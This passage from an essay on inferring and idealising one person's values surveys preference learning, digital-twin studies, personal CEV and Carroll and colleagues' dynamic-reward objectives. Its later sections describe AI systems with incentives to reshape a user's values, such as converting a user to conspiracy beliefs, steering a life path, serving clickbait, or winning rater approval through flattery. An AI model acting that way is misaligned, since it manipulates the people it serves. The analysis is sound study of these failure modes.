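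Suppose Mara picks a cautious fund over a risky one 73% of the time. By the formula, *β* multiplied by the difference in value must be about 1. Her *β* could be 1, in which case she values the cautious fund 1 point more. She could be more careless, with a *β* of 0.5, and value it 2 points more. Her *β* could even be −1, which would mean that she prefers the risky fund by 1 point but tends to pick whatever she likes less. The AI can't tell which of these is true by watching her choose between the same two funds again.

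Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result, that a person's behaviour alone doesn't show what she wants. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which scores outcomes by how much she wants them, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all her biases. The AI sees only the behaviour, *p*(*R*). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so the AI can't rule out any reward function from behaviour alone, even if it can predict everything Mara will ever do.

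The natural remedy is to prefer simple explanations, but three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- Mara wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour regardless.
- Mara wants to do exactly what she does, and she is perfectly rational.
- Mara wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and she always picks the worst option.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. A realistic explanation has to describe her biases and her values separately, which Armstrong and Mindermann expect to take more bits. Reversing both the values and the planner in a realistic explanation adds almost nothing to its length, so an AI that favours simplicity has little reason to prefer "Mara wants to live and sometimes forgets her pills" to "Mara wants to die and usually forgets not to take them". Complexity depends on the programming language,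 so these results hold only for languages that don't have the right answer built in.

Whatever policy the AI follows, under some reward function it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall. If the largest possible shortfall for Mara is 1,000 units, the AI can't rule out leaving her 500 units worse off than the best policy would.

The AI therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, assumptions about values or rationality that no amount of observed behaviour can supply. People must share many of them, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. The AI would then learn more from the pension Mara chose after two weeks of reading than from the insurance she added in ten seconds at a checkout. They think this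 may avoid the problem with simplicity. It presumes that Mara is trying to do well by her own standards, which is plausible but still a normative assumption.

Another approach is to study Mara's mistakes where her goals are obvious. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes earlier work of this kind, including a system that estimated people's driving skill using the fact that they didn't want to hit obstacles. Mara could play a game for money in which one option is worth 1 point more than the other. If she picks it 73% of the time, her *β* is about 1. If she then picks the cautious fund 88% of the time in real life, the AI can infer that she values it about 2 points more. This inference holds only if she is as careful in the game as she is with her savings, which the AI would have to check.

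The AI also has to separate what Mara wants from what she believes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether observed choices determine a person's rewards, her beliefs about what will happen, and how much she discounts the future. In general they don't, although a known reward can help reveal beliefs, as when a player serving in a match gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. Different reward functions can also produce identical behaviour. If Mara works late to earn a promotion, an AI might conclude that she enjoys working late. Both explanations predict what she does now, but an AI that thought she enjoyed it would keep filling her evenings with work after she got the promotion.

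People who are still learning what suits them reveal even less. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies "no-regret" learners, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed strategy. An observer can generally find out only which action such a learner likes best in each situation. If Mara tries several treatments for back pain and settles on swimming, the AI knows she likes swimming best, but not whether she would prefer massage or medication if the pool closed. It can learn more if her mistakes follow a pattern such as Boltzmann rationality, because how often she picks a worse option then indicates how much worse she finds it.

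### How well language models predict particular people

A language model could help by learning what sets Mara apart from other people. The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewed each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and the participants also completed surveys, personality tests and economic games with real money. The researchers then asked a language model to answer as each participant would, without showing it the answers they were testing. The revised version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026. Participants repeated the measures after two weeks, which showed how consistently they answer.

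| Measure | Model given only demographics | Model given interview and surveys | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey, answers matched | 60.4% | 72.8% | 79.5% |
| Big Five personality traits, correlation | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Economic games, average error from 0 to 1 (lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

On the social survey, the interviews and surveys closed about 65% of the gap between a demographic guess and the person's own consistency. Most of the raw accuracy requires no knowledge of the person, since giving everybody the most common answer would match 59.3% of responses. An open model that the researchers trained on other participants' answers to the same questions reached 75.2%.

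Researchers use a person's own consistency as a practical ceiling on a model's accuracy, but a model can exceed it. If Mara would answer yes to a question nine times out of ten, two of her answers agree 82% of the time, while a model that always predicts yes is right 90% of the time. Published figures can also mislead when they divide a model's accuracy by the person's consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the well-known 85% from an earlier version of the study is such a ratio, not the share of answers that matched. It also notes that the study tested answers to questionnaires and tasks, and did not follow anyone over a long period.

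Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They ran 19 preregistered studies with 1,784 people who had already answered over 500 questions about themselves. They compared each person with a *digital twin*, a language model given that person's earlier answers in its prompt, on 164 outcomes. They scored each answer by how close it was to the person's, so answering 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale earns 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Models with only demographic information scored 0.746, models with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629.

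The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20, compared with 0.15 for the demographic models, so the extra data helped rank people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. A demographic model might give both a 3, while the twins give 3 and 5. The twins rank the two correctly but are still one point off for each. An AI that has to decide how much risk Mara will accept needs to know the actual level, not just how she ranks against other people.

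The two studies used different models and materials, and either difference could explain part of the gap. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, but the newer models they tried, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not do much better. Their questions ranged from luxury goods to algorithmic hiring, and many were new. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. A model probably does best on subjects the person has already talked about.

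Studies with other data fall in between. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built models of 500 members of a long-running German household panel and tested them on 183 questions. The best accuracy was 78.8%, on the same distance-based scale Peng and colleagues used, and the best correlation was 0.59. The models did better with a person's raw answers than with a written summary of them, which is a reason for Mara's AI to keep her original records. They also report that the first twins in the 2,058-person dataset used by Peng and colleagues scored about 72% on held-out questions, or 88% of the participants' own consistency.

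Simulated answers can match a group's average while completely failing to represent any one person in it. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, note that randomly swapping simulated answers between people would leave the average unchanged but destroy all information about individuals. They reconstructed 12 behavioural studies and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about who differed from the average. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found a similar problem with personality tests, where many models' scores stayed close to those people typically get.

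The error from moving an estimate towards the average matters more to Mara than to a market researcher, because her AI serves only her. Suppose she wants 10% of her 1,000 units in shares and people like her usually want 50%. A model that moves its estimate halfway towards the average would invest 300 units instead of 100. The risk is greatest where her preferences are furthest from the average.

Of these tests, economic games are the closest to managing money, and interviews and surveys did not help in them. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when incentives change. The models also behaved more rationally than the participants did, a pattern Peng and colleagues also saw. This is a problem for an AI meant to correct Mara's mistakes, because an overly rational model of her leaves out some of her less rational choices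 before anyone has decided which of them were mistakes.

### Replacing a false belief

Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) describe a man who wants to drink from a glass because he thinks it contains water, but it contains bleach. Someone who predicted his behaviour perfectly would predict that he drinks it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, used the case to explain its basic operation. The AI models how the man decides, separates his values from his beliefs, replaces "this is water" with "this is bleach", and runs the decision again. Because he values water and not bleach, the corrected decision is to choose a different glass. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) describes another case, in which a man wants to see somebody hanged until he learns that the person is the defence attorney and not the accused.

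The AI can correct for a person's mistaken beliefs only if it already knows which part of a decision reflects their beliefs rather than their desires. Someone reaching for a glass of bleach might believe it is water or might want to drink bleach. We assume they believe it is water because we know what people are like, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann meant.

Other corrections have no such obvious answer. Suppose Mara refuses a coin toss that would win her 150 units or lose her 100, although she knows the odds perfectly well. If a lost unit hurts twice as much as a gained unit pleases, the toss is worth

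½ × 150 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −25.

An AI that treats Mara's aversion to loss as a bias would drop the factor of 2, value the toss at +25 and accept it for her. Yudkowsky thinks the AI must do something about such preferences, because experimenters can exploit them to make people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. But Mara may really suffer more from a loss, in which case the AI should count that suffering even if it stops valuing outcomes relative to what she has now.

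### Ideal advisors and personal CEV

Philosophers had similar ideas long before anyone applied them to AI. In 1874, Henry Sidgwick considered whether a person's good is what he would want if he accurately foresaw all the consequences of his options. A simple version fails because a fully informed person needs different things. Mara may need a blood test, but a Mara who knew everything would already know the result and wouldn't want one. *Ideal advisor theories* are therefore based on what the informed Mara would advise the real Mara to do. The informed Mara must understand her situation and her possible lives "both intellectually and imaginatively" (Norlin 1995).

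Personal CEV turns this into a procedure. Yudkowsky's description of CEV refers to what we would want if we knew more, thought faster and were more the people we wished to be. For Mara, the steps would be roughly:

1. Build an accurate model of how she makes decisions.
2. Separate what she values from what she believes.
3. Replace her mistaken beliefs with the AI's better ones.
4. Let the model reason for longer, learn more about itself, and possibly choose some changes to itself.
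5. Repeat this from different starting points, and act where the results agree.

Christiano's proposal to let a simulated person reflect for a very long time is a similar approach. Yudkowsky explains the need for such steps by comparison with a chess program, which can't use an instruction to make "good moves" until somebody defines a good move in terms it can calculate. He admits that a realistic model of a human decision would be very messy, so separating its parts would be far harder than this list suggests.

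Muehlhauser and Williamson stress that the theories and the procedure have different purposes. A theory of what is good for Mara should give a plausible answer in every possible case. Personal CEV only has to help an AI find out what is good for her with reasonable accuracy, so a strange case that refutes the theory may not be a serious problem for the procedure.

### Sobel's objections

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the whole approach is unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson present his case as four objections. One is that Mara has too many idealised versions. What she cares about varies over her life, so there is a version for every moment, and these may give conflicting advice. Choosing one seems arbitrary, combining them requires a way to weigh them, and nobody has shown that they would all agree.

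Two other objections start from the claims that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can spoil their judgement of another. If both are true, the order in which an idealised Mara tries out lives can determine her advice.

Suppose she compares life in a city, with 80 points of comfort and 40 of companionship, to life in a village, with 40 of comfort and 80 of companionship. She judges each new life against the one she is used to and counts losses double. If she lives in the city first, moving to the village loses her 40 points of comfort, which she counts as 80, and gains her 40 of companionship. The move scores −40, so she advises the real Mara to stay in the city. If she lives in the village first, moving to the city scores −40 for the same reason, so she recommends the village. The facts and her starting values are the same in both cases, but the AI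 would spend Mara's 1,000 units in different places.

Trying every order quickly becomes impractical, since ten lives have 3,628,800 possible orders. The AI could sample some orders and act only on conclusions that hold in nearly all of them. A lonely life with 20 points of each good would lose to the city and the village in every order, so the AI could safely rule it out. It should ask Mara about the choice between the city and the village.

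Sobel considers amnesia the most plausible solution. The idealised Mara would forget each life before starting the next and get all her memories back at the end. But he objects that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. The Mara who remembers both lives would have an outlook that she had in neither the city nor the village, and might be unable to judge either life properly.

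Repeated amnesia might also drive her insane. The designer could require an advisor who stays sane, but no suitable one may exist, because anyone enough like Mara to speak for her might break down under the process.

Sobel's last objection is that an advisor who has known an almost perfect existence might decide that the real Mara would be better off dead. Death may sometimes be better for a person, but Sobel worries that the advisor would judge Mara's life by contrast with that existence, as someone might judge life after a severe brain injury against life before it. An AI that accepted the advice would kill Mara even though she was content.

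### A parliament of possible Maras

Muehlhauser and Williamson respond by proposing a parliament, an idea they adapt from Nick Bostrom. The AI simulates versions of Mara that start at different times and develop along different paths, then appoints some of them as delegates, who vote and trade with each other.

Trading votes lets delegates protect what matters most to them. Suppose five of nine delegates prefer the city and four the village, while four want to spend money on travel and five don't. If they voted on each question separately, the city and no travel would win. But suppose the four who want travel are all city delegates who care much more about travel than about the city, and the village delegates care much more about the village than about travel. If those eight trade votes, the village and travel both win by eight to one.

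The parliament lets the many voices reach a decision, and it needs no amnesia because no delegate lives every life. But that also leaves no delegate able to compare all the lives from experience, so delegates may misjudge lives they haven't led. Muehlhauser and Williamson accept this flaw in a practical procedure if the outcome is good enough. They admit that the parliament may not prevent delegates from judging that the real Mara would be better off dead.

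The result also depends on which simulated versions of Mara are included. If most of the simulated lives drove her mad, a random selection would produce a mad majority. The designer could change the outcome by simulating twenty paths through the city and two through the village. And if the simulations are detailed enough to be conscious, the AI creates people to consult them, and someone then has to look after them.

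Yudkowsky called the parliament the best available answer to the problem of many voices, but he would avoid amnesia differently, by having the advisor model what Mara would experience without having the experiences itself. The advisor would then have no memories to erase and no habits from one life that could distort its view of the next. It would judge possible lives by Mara's present values, including how much she now cares about satisfying desires she might later acquire.

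He gives the example of heroin. If he became an addict, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, and a good advisor should know this. But the strength of an addict's craving is no reason to give heroin to someone who doesn't have the craving yet. An advisor that lived through the addiction might take the craving as a reason to give him heroin.

Yudkowsky answers the worry about death similarly. His advisor would evaluate outcomes rather than gains or losses relative to its own position, using an accurate model of how the real Mara feels about her life. It would see that an improvement brings her joy, even if the result is far from perfect.

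In the example of the city and the village, this advisor adds the points and gives each life 120, whichever it considers first. That removes the effect of order, but it assumes that the advisor knows what companionship is worth to Mara. If people can learn this only by living in the village, Sobel's starting claim is still a problem for this approach. Yudkowsky also said he didn't know how an advisor could hold accurate values about conscious experiences without being conscious itself.

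### Whether the advisor still speaks for her

Some lives would change Mara too much for this kind of comparison, and an improved Mara may no longer be able to speak for her. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, asks how we could choose between a religious and a secular life, or between the arts and business, when each choice would make us a different person with different loves and aversions. According to Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Rosati argues that the judgements of our fully informed selves have no authority over us.

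Long reflection would also make the advisor fail a fixed-reference test. If she stays 99% similar from each year to the next, as assumed earlier, she would be only 37% like Mara after 100 years of simulated thought and almost nothing like Mara after 1,000.

But an advisor can advise Mara well without being Mara, as her doctor does. The doctor's advice has authority because it serves ends that Mara has, such as staying alive and avoiding pain, and she can ask for the reasons. Norlin reports that Rosati's own argument starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what she cares about. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* similarly says that the standards for judging a life shouldn't be completely alien to the person's goals.

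Rosati objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that the theories should count personal ideals among those motivations. Suppose Mara is anxious about money and wishes she weren't. One idealised version of her has become calm and generous, another has become ruthless, and each is 60% like her. The calm version has a better claim to advise her because Mara already wants to become like that. A measure of likeness would score the two equally, so the AI should instead ask whether Mara would endorse the changes that produced each version.

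Some philosophers reject Rosati's starting point. Sarch (2010) concludes that none of five arguments she gives for it works, where the claim is that something can be good for a person only if that person is capable of caring about it. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, describes James Griffin's view that it is reasonable to desire only what is already good. If Sarch or Griffin is right, Mara's good could include things that no version of her would ask for. The AI's designer would then have to give it a source of information about what is good for her that doesn't rely on her values.

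### Following the norms of a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an AI with a narrow task should follow standards for that task, and a general assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant. They think the people affected should negotiate and agree on that ideal. Mara's preferences would still be important evidence about how to help her, but satisfying them would no longer define success.

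Suppose Mara tells her AI to put 900 of her 1,000 units into a friend's restaurant. An AI that maximises her idealised preferences has to estimate whether the instruction reflects what she really values. Say that obeying is worth 100 points if it does and −300 if it doesn't. At 70% confidence, obeying is worth

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20,

so the AI refuses. At 80% it is worth +20, and the AI obeys. Nobody can yet estimate a person's values accurately enough to rely on a difference of ten percentage points. An AI that follows the norms of a good financial assistant would explain that most of her savings could disappear, check that she understands, perhaps ask again the next day, and then do as she says. It would also warn someone about to drink bleach, without first calculating his idealised values.

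The main advantage of agreed norms is that a mistaken model of Mara does less damage, because the norms require the AI to inform her and leave her free to correct it. But she may insist and lose the 900 units, which an accurate idealising AI would have saved. Agreed norms might also suit typical clients better than they suit Mara, who may want an assistant that overrules her. No profession has worked out how to serve one client for 300 years or divide its duties among ten uploads, so designers would have to invent norms for the hardest cases.

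Giving an AI a role doesn't remove the need to learn values either, since a good assistant has to know what its client is trying to achieve. But the role does guide the AI when the client's values don't settle a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between a democratic country, where one risks poverty, and a richer country without political freedom. A person may neither prefer one nor find them equally good. An AI that has to score each country will pick one anyway and might start arranging the move. A good assistant would describe both lives and let Mara decide.

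## Choosing between a person's earlier, present and later values

A good assistant can leave a hard choice to Mara, but this doesn't help when Mara at 40 and Mara at 70 would choose differently. Parfit describes such a conflict in *Later Selves and Moral Principles*. A young Russian nobleman, a socialist, will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that nobody can revoke without his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man asking for her consent as a corrupted later self.

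If he does change his mind in middle age, his wife may feel that only the young man could release her from the promise, and that he is no longer there to ask. At 40, Mara could put her AI in the same position by telling it to give 500 of her units to a charity when she turns 70, and to ignore her if she objects. The puzzle remains even if she is the same person at both ages, because one person can give conflicting orders.

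The young man's side is easier to take because his ideals are generous. If he had been a fanatic who pledged the land to a militia, and had grown kinder with age, few people would want his wife to keep her promise. So earlier values don't have authority over later ones just because they came first. The reason for the change matters too. If the older man has learned that gifts of land left other peasants in debt, he may have the same values and better information, and the young man might have wanted the document revoked. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard objects to the young man's approach because he treats his later self as an opponent to outwit, although the later choices will also be his own.

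### Advance directives in dementia

An *advance directive* is the nearest real equivalent of the nobleman's document. It states which treatments a person would want if she could no longer decide for herself. Suppose Mara writes at 60 that she wants no life-prolonging treatment once she has stopped recognising her family. At 80 she doesn't recognise them, but she enjoys music, meals and the garden. She catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and her AI has to decide whether she should receive them.

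In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a person's earlier decisions should keep their authority after she develops dementia. He discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. Dworkin imagines that she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He distinguishes *experiential interests*, such as pleasure and comfort, from *critical interests*, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own standards. Treatment would serve Margo's experiential interests but could defeat a critical interest in not spending the end of her life in a state she had thought degrading. Dworkin also argues that autonomy is the ability to shape a life according to one's own character. In his view, someone with severe dementia can no longer do this, so her present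 wishes don't cancel the decision she made when she could.

Rebecca Dresser, a scholar of law and medicine, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that people often write directives with little idea of what dementia will be like for them. Patients who remain competent can change their minds once they become ill, but people with dementia have lost that chance by then. Dresser also doubted that most people plan their lives as a whole in the way Dworkin supposes. In her view, doctors and the law should protect the patient as they are now, whose experiences the treatment will affect.

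In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska argued that both sides overlook what many patients can still do. A woman who can't plan her week may still believe that some things are worth caring about, such as being useful to others, and feel that she would be wrong to stop caring. Jaworska thinks this capacity to value is enough for some autonomy, and that carers can do the planning. If Mara at 80 still values her garden in this way, the AI has both her earlier and her present values to weigh. If she only feels pleasure there, Jaworska's argument gives the present Mara less authority, though Dresser's still applies.

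In 2020 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands ruled that a doctor may carry out euthanasia on the basis of an earlier written request from a patient with advanced dementia. The patient in that case had written that she wanted to die when she herself thought the time was right, but once her dementia was advanced, she could no longer judge this consistently. A designer can avoid some of this ambiguity by having the AI ask Mara at 60 whether her directive should apply even if she seems happy. The AI would then know what she meant, but Dresser would still deny that her answer settles what the AI should do.

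### Predicting what the earlier self would have chosen

Directives cover few of the decisions that come up, so doctors often ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies and found that these surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler later proposed a *patient preference predictor*, which would estimate a patient's choice from the choices of similar people. In 2024 Brian Earp, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed training a language model on the patient's own words instead, including emails, social media posts and records of past treatment decisions. Doctors and relatives could then take the model's prediction of the patient's choice into account.

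The identity objection is that the model learns from someone whose values the present patient may no longer share. If dementia has changed her enough, following the model means treating one woman according to the wishes of another, on views that tie identity to psychology. Even if she is the same person, the model speaks for only one period of her life. Suppose it predicts the yes-or-no choices of Mara at 60 with 90% accuracy, while Mara at 80 would agree with her earlier self 60% of the time. If the model's errors are unrelated to these disagreements, its predictions match the wishes of Mara at 80 in

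0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58%

of cases, which is little better than tossing a coin.

The objection is weak for a healthy woman who is knocked unconscious, since she has had no time to develop different values. It is strongest in slow dementia, where testing is also hardest. Researchers can check predictions against the answers of people who are still competent, but this doesn't show what patients who can't answer want. And if Dworkin is right, the AI needs to predict what the earlier Mara would choose. So the model helps the AI follow her earlier values, but it can't show that the AI should follow them.

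### An AI that can change the values it is judged by

Dementia changes Mara's values whatever the AI does. In other cases, the AI's actions determine which values she ends up with. Carroll and colleagues model these cases as a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. An ordinary Markov decision process has states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a fixed reward function that scores each step. In the dynamic version, the person also has a cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function *R*_θ, and the AI's action affects both the next θ and the next state of the world.

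In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob normally rates being left alone at 10 and being shown the theories at −100. If the AI shows them to him, he becomes a believer, who rates being left alone at −100 and being shown more at 100. No course of action is best by both reward functions. If the AI scores each round by whatever Bob believes at the start of it, three rounds of conspiracy theories earn

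−100 + 100 + 100 = 100,

and three rounds of leaving him alone earn 30. The AI does better by converting him, although he would hate the idea beforehand.

Mara's case works the same way over ten years. On path X her values stay as they are, and she rates each year at 6. On path Y the AI spends the first year steering her into a quiet, undemanding life, after which her values change. Her old values rate each year of that life at 2, and her new values rate it at 9. Three natural ways of scoring the paths give different totals:

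| Values used | Path X | Path Y |
|---|---|---|
| Those she starts with | 60 | 10 × 2 = 20 |
| Those she holds each year | 60 | 2 + 9 × 9 = 83 |
| Those she ends with on each path | 60 | 10 × 9 = 90 |

Path Y trails by 11 points to 12 after two years and leads by 20 to 18 after three, if each year is scored by the person's values in that year. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change. An AI that scores each moment by the person's values at that moment, and plans far enough ahead, will always have an incentive to cause the change if the person's average reward would be higher in the long run after it.

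### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows each one applied to Mara, assuming that path X would happen if the AI did nothing.

| Objective | How it scores the AI's conduct | Path for Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each year by the values she holds that year | Y |
| Final reward | Every year by the values she holds at the end | Y |
| Initial reward | Every year by the values she holds at the start | X |
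| Natural shifts reward | Each year by the values she would probably have held then without the AI | X |
| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the AI must leave the development of her values as it would have been without it | X |
| Myopic reward | By her current values, looking only one step ahead | X |
| Privileged reward | Every year by one set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set |
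| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could come to hold must rate the AI's conduct at least as highly as inaction | X |

ParetoUD stands for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability". Among the policies that pass its test, it accepts only those that the AI can't improve by one set of values without making them worse by another.

Most of the objectives that choose path X reward manipulation in other cases, though they look safer here. Initial reward protects Bob only if he starts as a sceptic. If he starts as a believer, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Retraining the AI on his latest preferences may not help, because a believer will ask for more of the same.

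Maximising initial reward can also lead someone to abandon the values it is meant to serve. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet, though poetry would make him miserable. An AI that maximises his initial values encourages him to write. He comes to hate being a poet and rates each step of his new life at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him because its goal refers only to what he wanted at the start. Natural shifts reward fails Derek too, because without the AI he would have kept his ambition and never acted on it.

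Myopic reward removes plans that take many steps to earn reward. But some influence is rewarded immediately, as when a recommender system shows clickbait that people enjoy now but that makes them distrust later recommendations. Final reward is the most permissive, since an AI optimizing it would convert Bob even if it could act only once. Privileged reward, which includes personal CEV, is only as good as the values the designer picks, and even well-chosen values can repeat Derek's problem.

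A variant of the video game *Overcooked* shows that two of these objectives can lead a robot to interfere in opposite ways. A person and a robot cook together, and the person comes to like a task more each time he does it. At first he enjoys only delivering finished soups. Each soup needs three onions, so he would have more to enjoy if he liked handling onions. A robot with the real-time objective therefore has a reason to block the plates until he starts carrying onions, while one with the initial objective has a reason to keep him away from the onions in case he comes to like them.

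Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD avoid the clear cases of manipulation, but they block too much help. In most of the examples, constrained real-time reward permits only inaction. ParetoUD usually does too, because it rules out any action that is worse than inaction by even one set of the person's values. It would stop the AI from encouraging Mara to study for a new career, for example, if the result were slightly worse than doing nothing by her present values.

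Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep Bob's numbers. Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge when she is tired and wants it once she has energy. Many people would accept nudging Diana but object to converting Bob, yet a rule that uses only the ratings and probabilities cannot treat the two cases differently. Mara's figures have the same limitation, since they would also fit a woman whose AI had helped her discover that she loved teaching.

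The examples are invented, and Carroll and colleagues decided which influence counts as undesirable. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people. The failures don't come from a shortage of data, because in every example the AI knows the person's reward functions and how they change. The model also can't directly express a preference about one's own future preferences, which is what the nobleman asks his wife to respect.

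Some current systems are trained on objectives similar to those that reward influence. Training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time resembles training on real-time reward, because users click according to what they want at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles training on final reward, because an answer can change the reader's opinion before the reader rates it, so flattery can get a high rating. The match is only approximate, since the raters may not be the users.

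### What later work has added

Kanwal and Tran think ParetoUD is too conservative to be useful, since inaction always passes it. They would let an AI pursue an estimate of the person's wellbeing within five constraints:

- The AI should not create lasting conflict between the person's wants, goals, commitments and values.
- The person's values at the end of the period should endorse what happened.
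- The AI should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- The AI should not increase factual errors that shape the person's preferences.
- The AI should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what she wants.

These constraints address different failures, so the AI has to satisfy them together. The endorsement constraint alone would accept path Y, because Mara would rate it at 9 a year by her final values. The limit on influence might reject it, depending on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran say the baseline could be minimal intervention, but for a pupil it might be what a human tutor would have done. They also warn that a baseline without intervention gives bad results when a person is already heading into addiction. A limit on the amount of change treats recovery and corruption alike, so somebody still has to say which changes are improvements.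 Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of the limit or the measure of distance.

Other researchers have looked for signs that a change is genuine. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studies real conversations with language models and includes instructions for classifying changes in a user's values. A change counts as distortion if, for example, the user accepts the AI's moral view with discomfort and later describes having been talked into it. The user must also link their regret to the AI. This high standard of evidence reduces false alarms, but it would miss Mara if the AI had converted her so thoroughly that she never felt regret.

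In *Moral Change or Noise?*, some participants' choices became more predictable over time and came to depend on fewer features of each case. An AI should prefer their earlier choices if they had stopped considering all the information, but their later ones if they had worked out what mattered to them. Determining which had happened would require knowing the reasons for their choices.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

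The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise between a person's selves in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). The person should weight the utility that each of her past, present and future selves assigns to an option, and choose the option with the highest total. He calls this the Aggregate Utility Solution, as Tomašev and colleagues note. It is a weighted sum like Harsanyi's, but it combines one person's selves instead of the members of a group, and its weights add up to 1.

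To apply this to Mara, the AI also needs to know how her new values would rate path X, though she never acquires them on that path. Suppose they would rate it at 3 a year, or 30 in total. If her old values get weight *w* and her new values get the rest, the totals are

*V*(X) = 60*w* + 30(1 − *w*) = 30 + 30*w*

*V*(Y) = 20*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 70*w*.

Path Y therefore wins whenever *w* is less than 0.6. With equal weights, Y scores 55 and X scores 45, and at 0.6 both score 48. The threshold depends only on the strength of each preference. Her old values favour X by 40 points and her new values favour Y by 60, so the paths tie when the old values get 60% of the weight.

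Unlike ParetoUD, this method gives every self some influence without giving any of them a veto. But it requires the selves' ratings to share a common scale. If the new Mara uses bigger numbers for preferences of the same strength, and her ratings should be halved, her preference for Y shrinks to 30 points and the threshold falls to about 0.43. Someone who weights the selves equally would then choose X. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers dispute whether such comparisons between a person's selves make sense.

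The weighted sum also adds up the value of each year, as all eight objectives do. James Griffin criticised this "totting-up" model of a good life. Mara might care about how her years fit together, for instance whether her later life builds on what she worked for at 40. Ten good but disconnected years could then be worth less to her than the sum of their separate values.

### Who sets the weights

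The present Mara is the obvious person to choose the weights because she is hiring the AI, but at 40 she could give her old values a weight of 1, which would turn Pettigrew's method into the initial-reward objective. The later Mara could reverse this as soon as she had the authority. If each year's Mara sets new weights, her plans can be inconsistent even when her choices are reasonable, as Carroll and colleagues warn. For example, Mara might start an expensive degree when she gives her future values 60% of the weight, and abandon it two years later when she gives them 30%.

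Fixing the weights by a neutral rule doesn't remove the AI's influence either. Suppose the AI weights each set of values by the share of the ten years for which she holds it. On path X she keeps her old values throughout, so it scores 60. On path Y she holds the old ones for one year and the new ones for nine, which gives

0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 90 = 83.

This is the same total as under real-time reward, and the AI has the same incentive to change her early. To avoid this, a designer must keep the AI's actions from affecting the weights. The designer could fix the weights before the AI starts work, or have someone other than the AI decide whether a new set of values deserves any weight. That decision would require standards that the formula doesn't supply.

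Mara could also exaggerate to influence the result. If she knows that the AI uses equal weights, she might claim that path Y rates −10 a year by her old values instead of 2. Path X would then win by 45 to −5. A later Mara could exaggerate in return, and Carroll and colleagues observe that this contest between selves has no natural end. They also doubt that weights and ratings are separate. When Mara rates path Y at 2, she may already have considered that her later self would enjoy it and decided that this should count for little. Applying a weight to that rating would then count the same judgement twice.

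Connectedness could be a starting point, because it weights a later self by how much of the present Mara survives in it. But it would give the least weight to her values after the largest changes, including changes she had wanted for years. The nobleman distrusted his later self because he expected it to be worse, not because it would be different. A rule that protects Mara from a worse later self has to take into account what she thinks of the change, and her opinion may differ before and after it.

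### Experiences that Mara can't judge in advance

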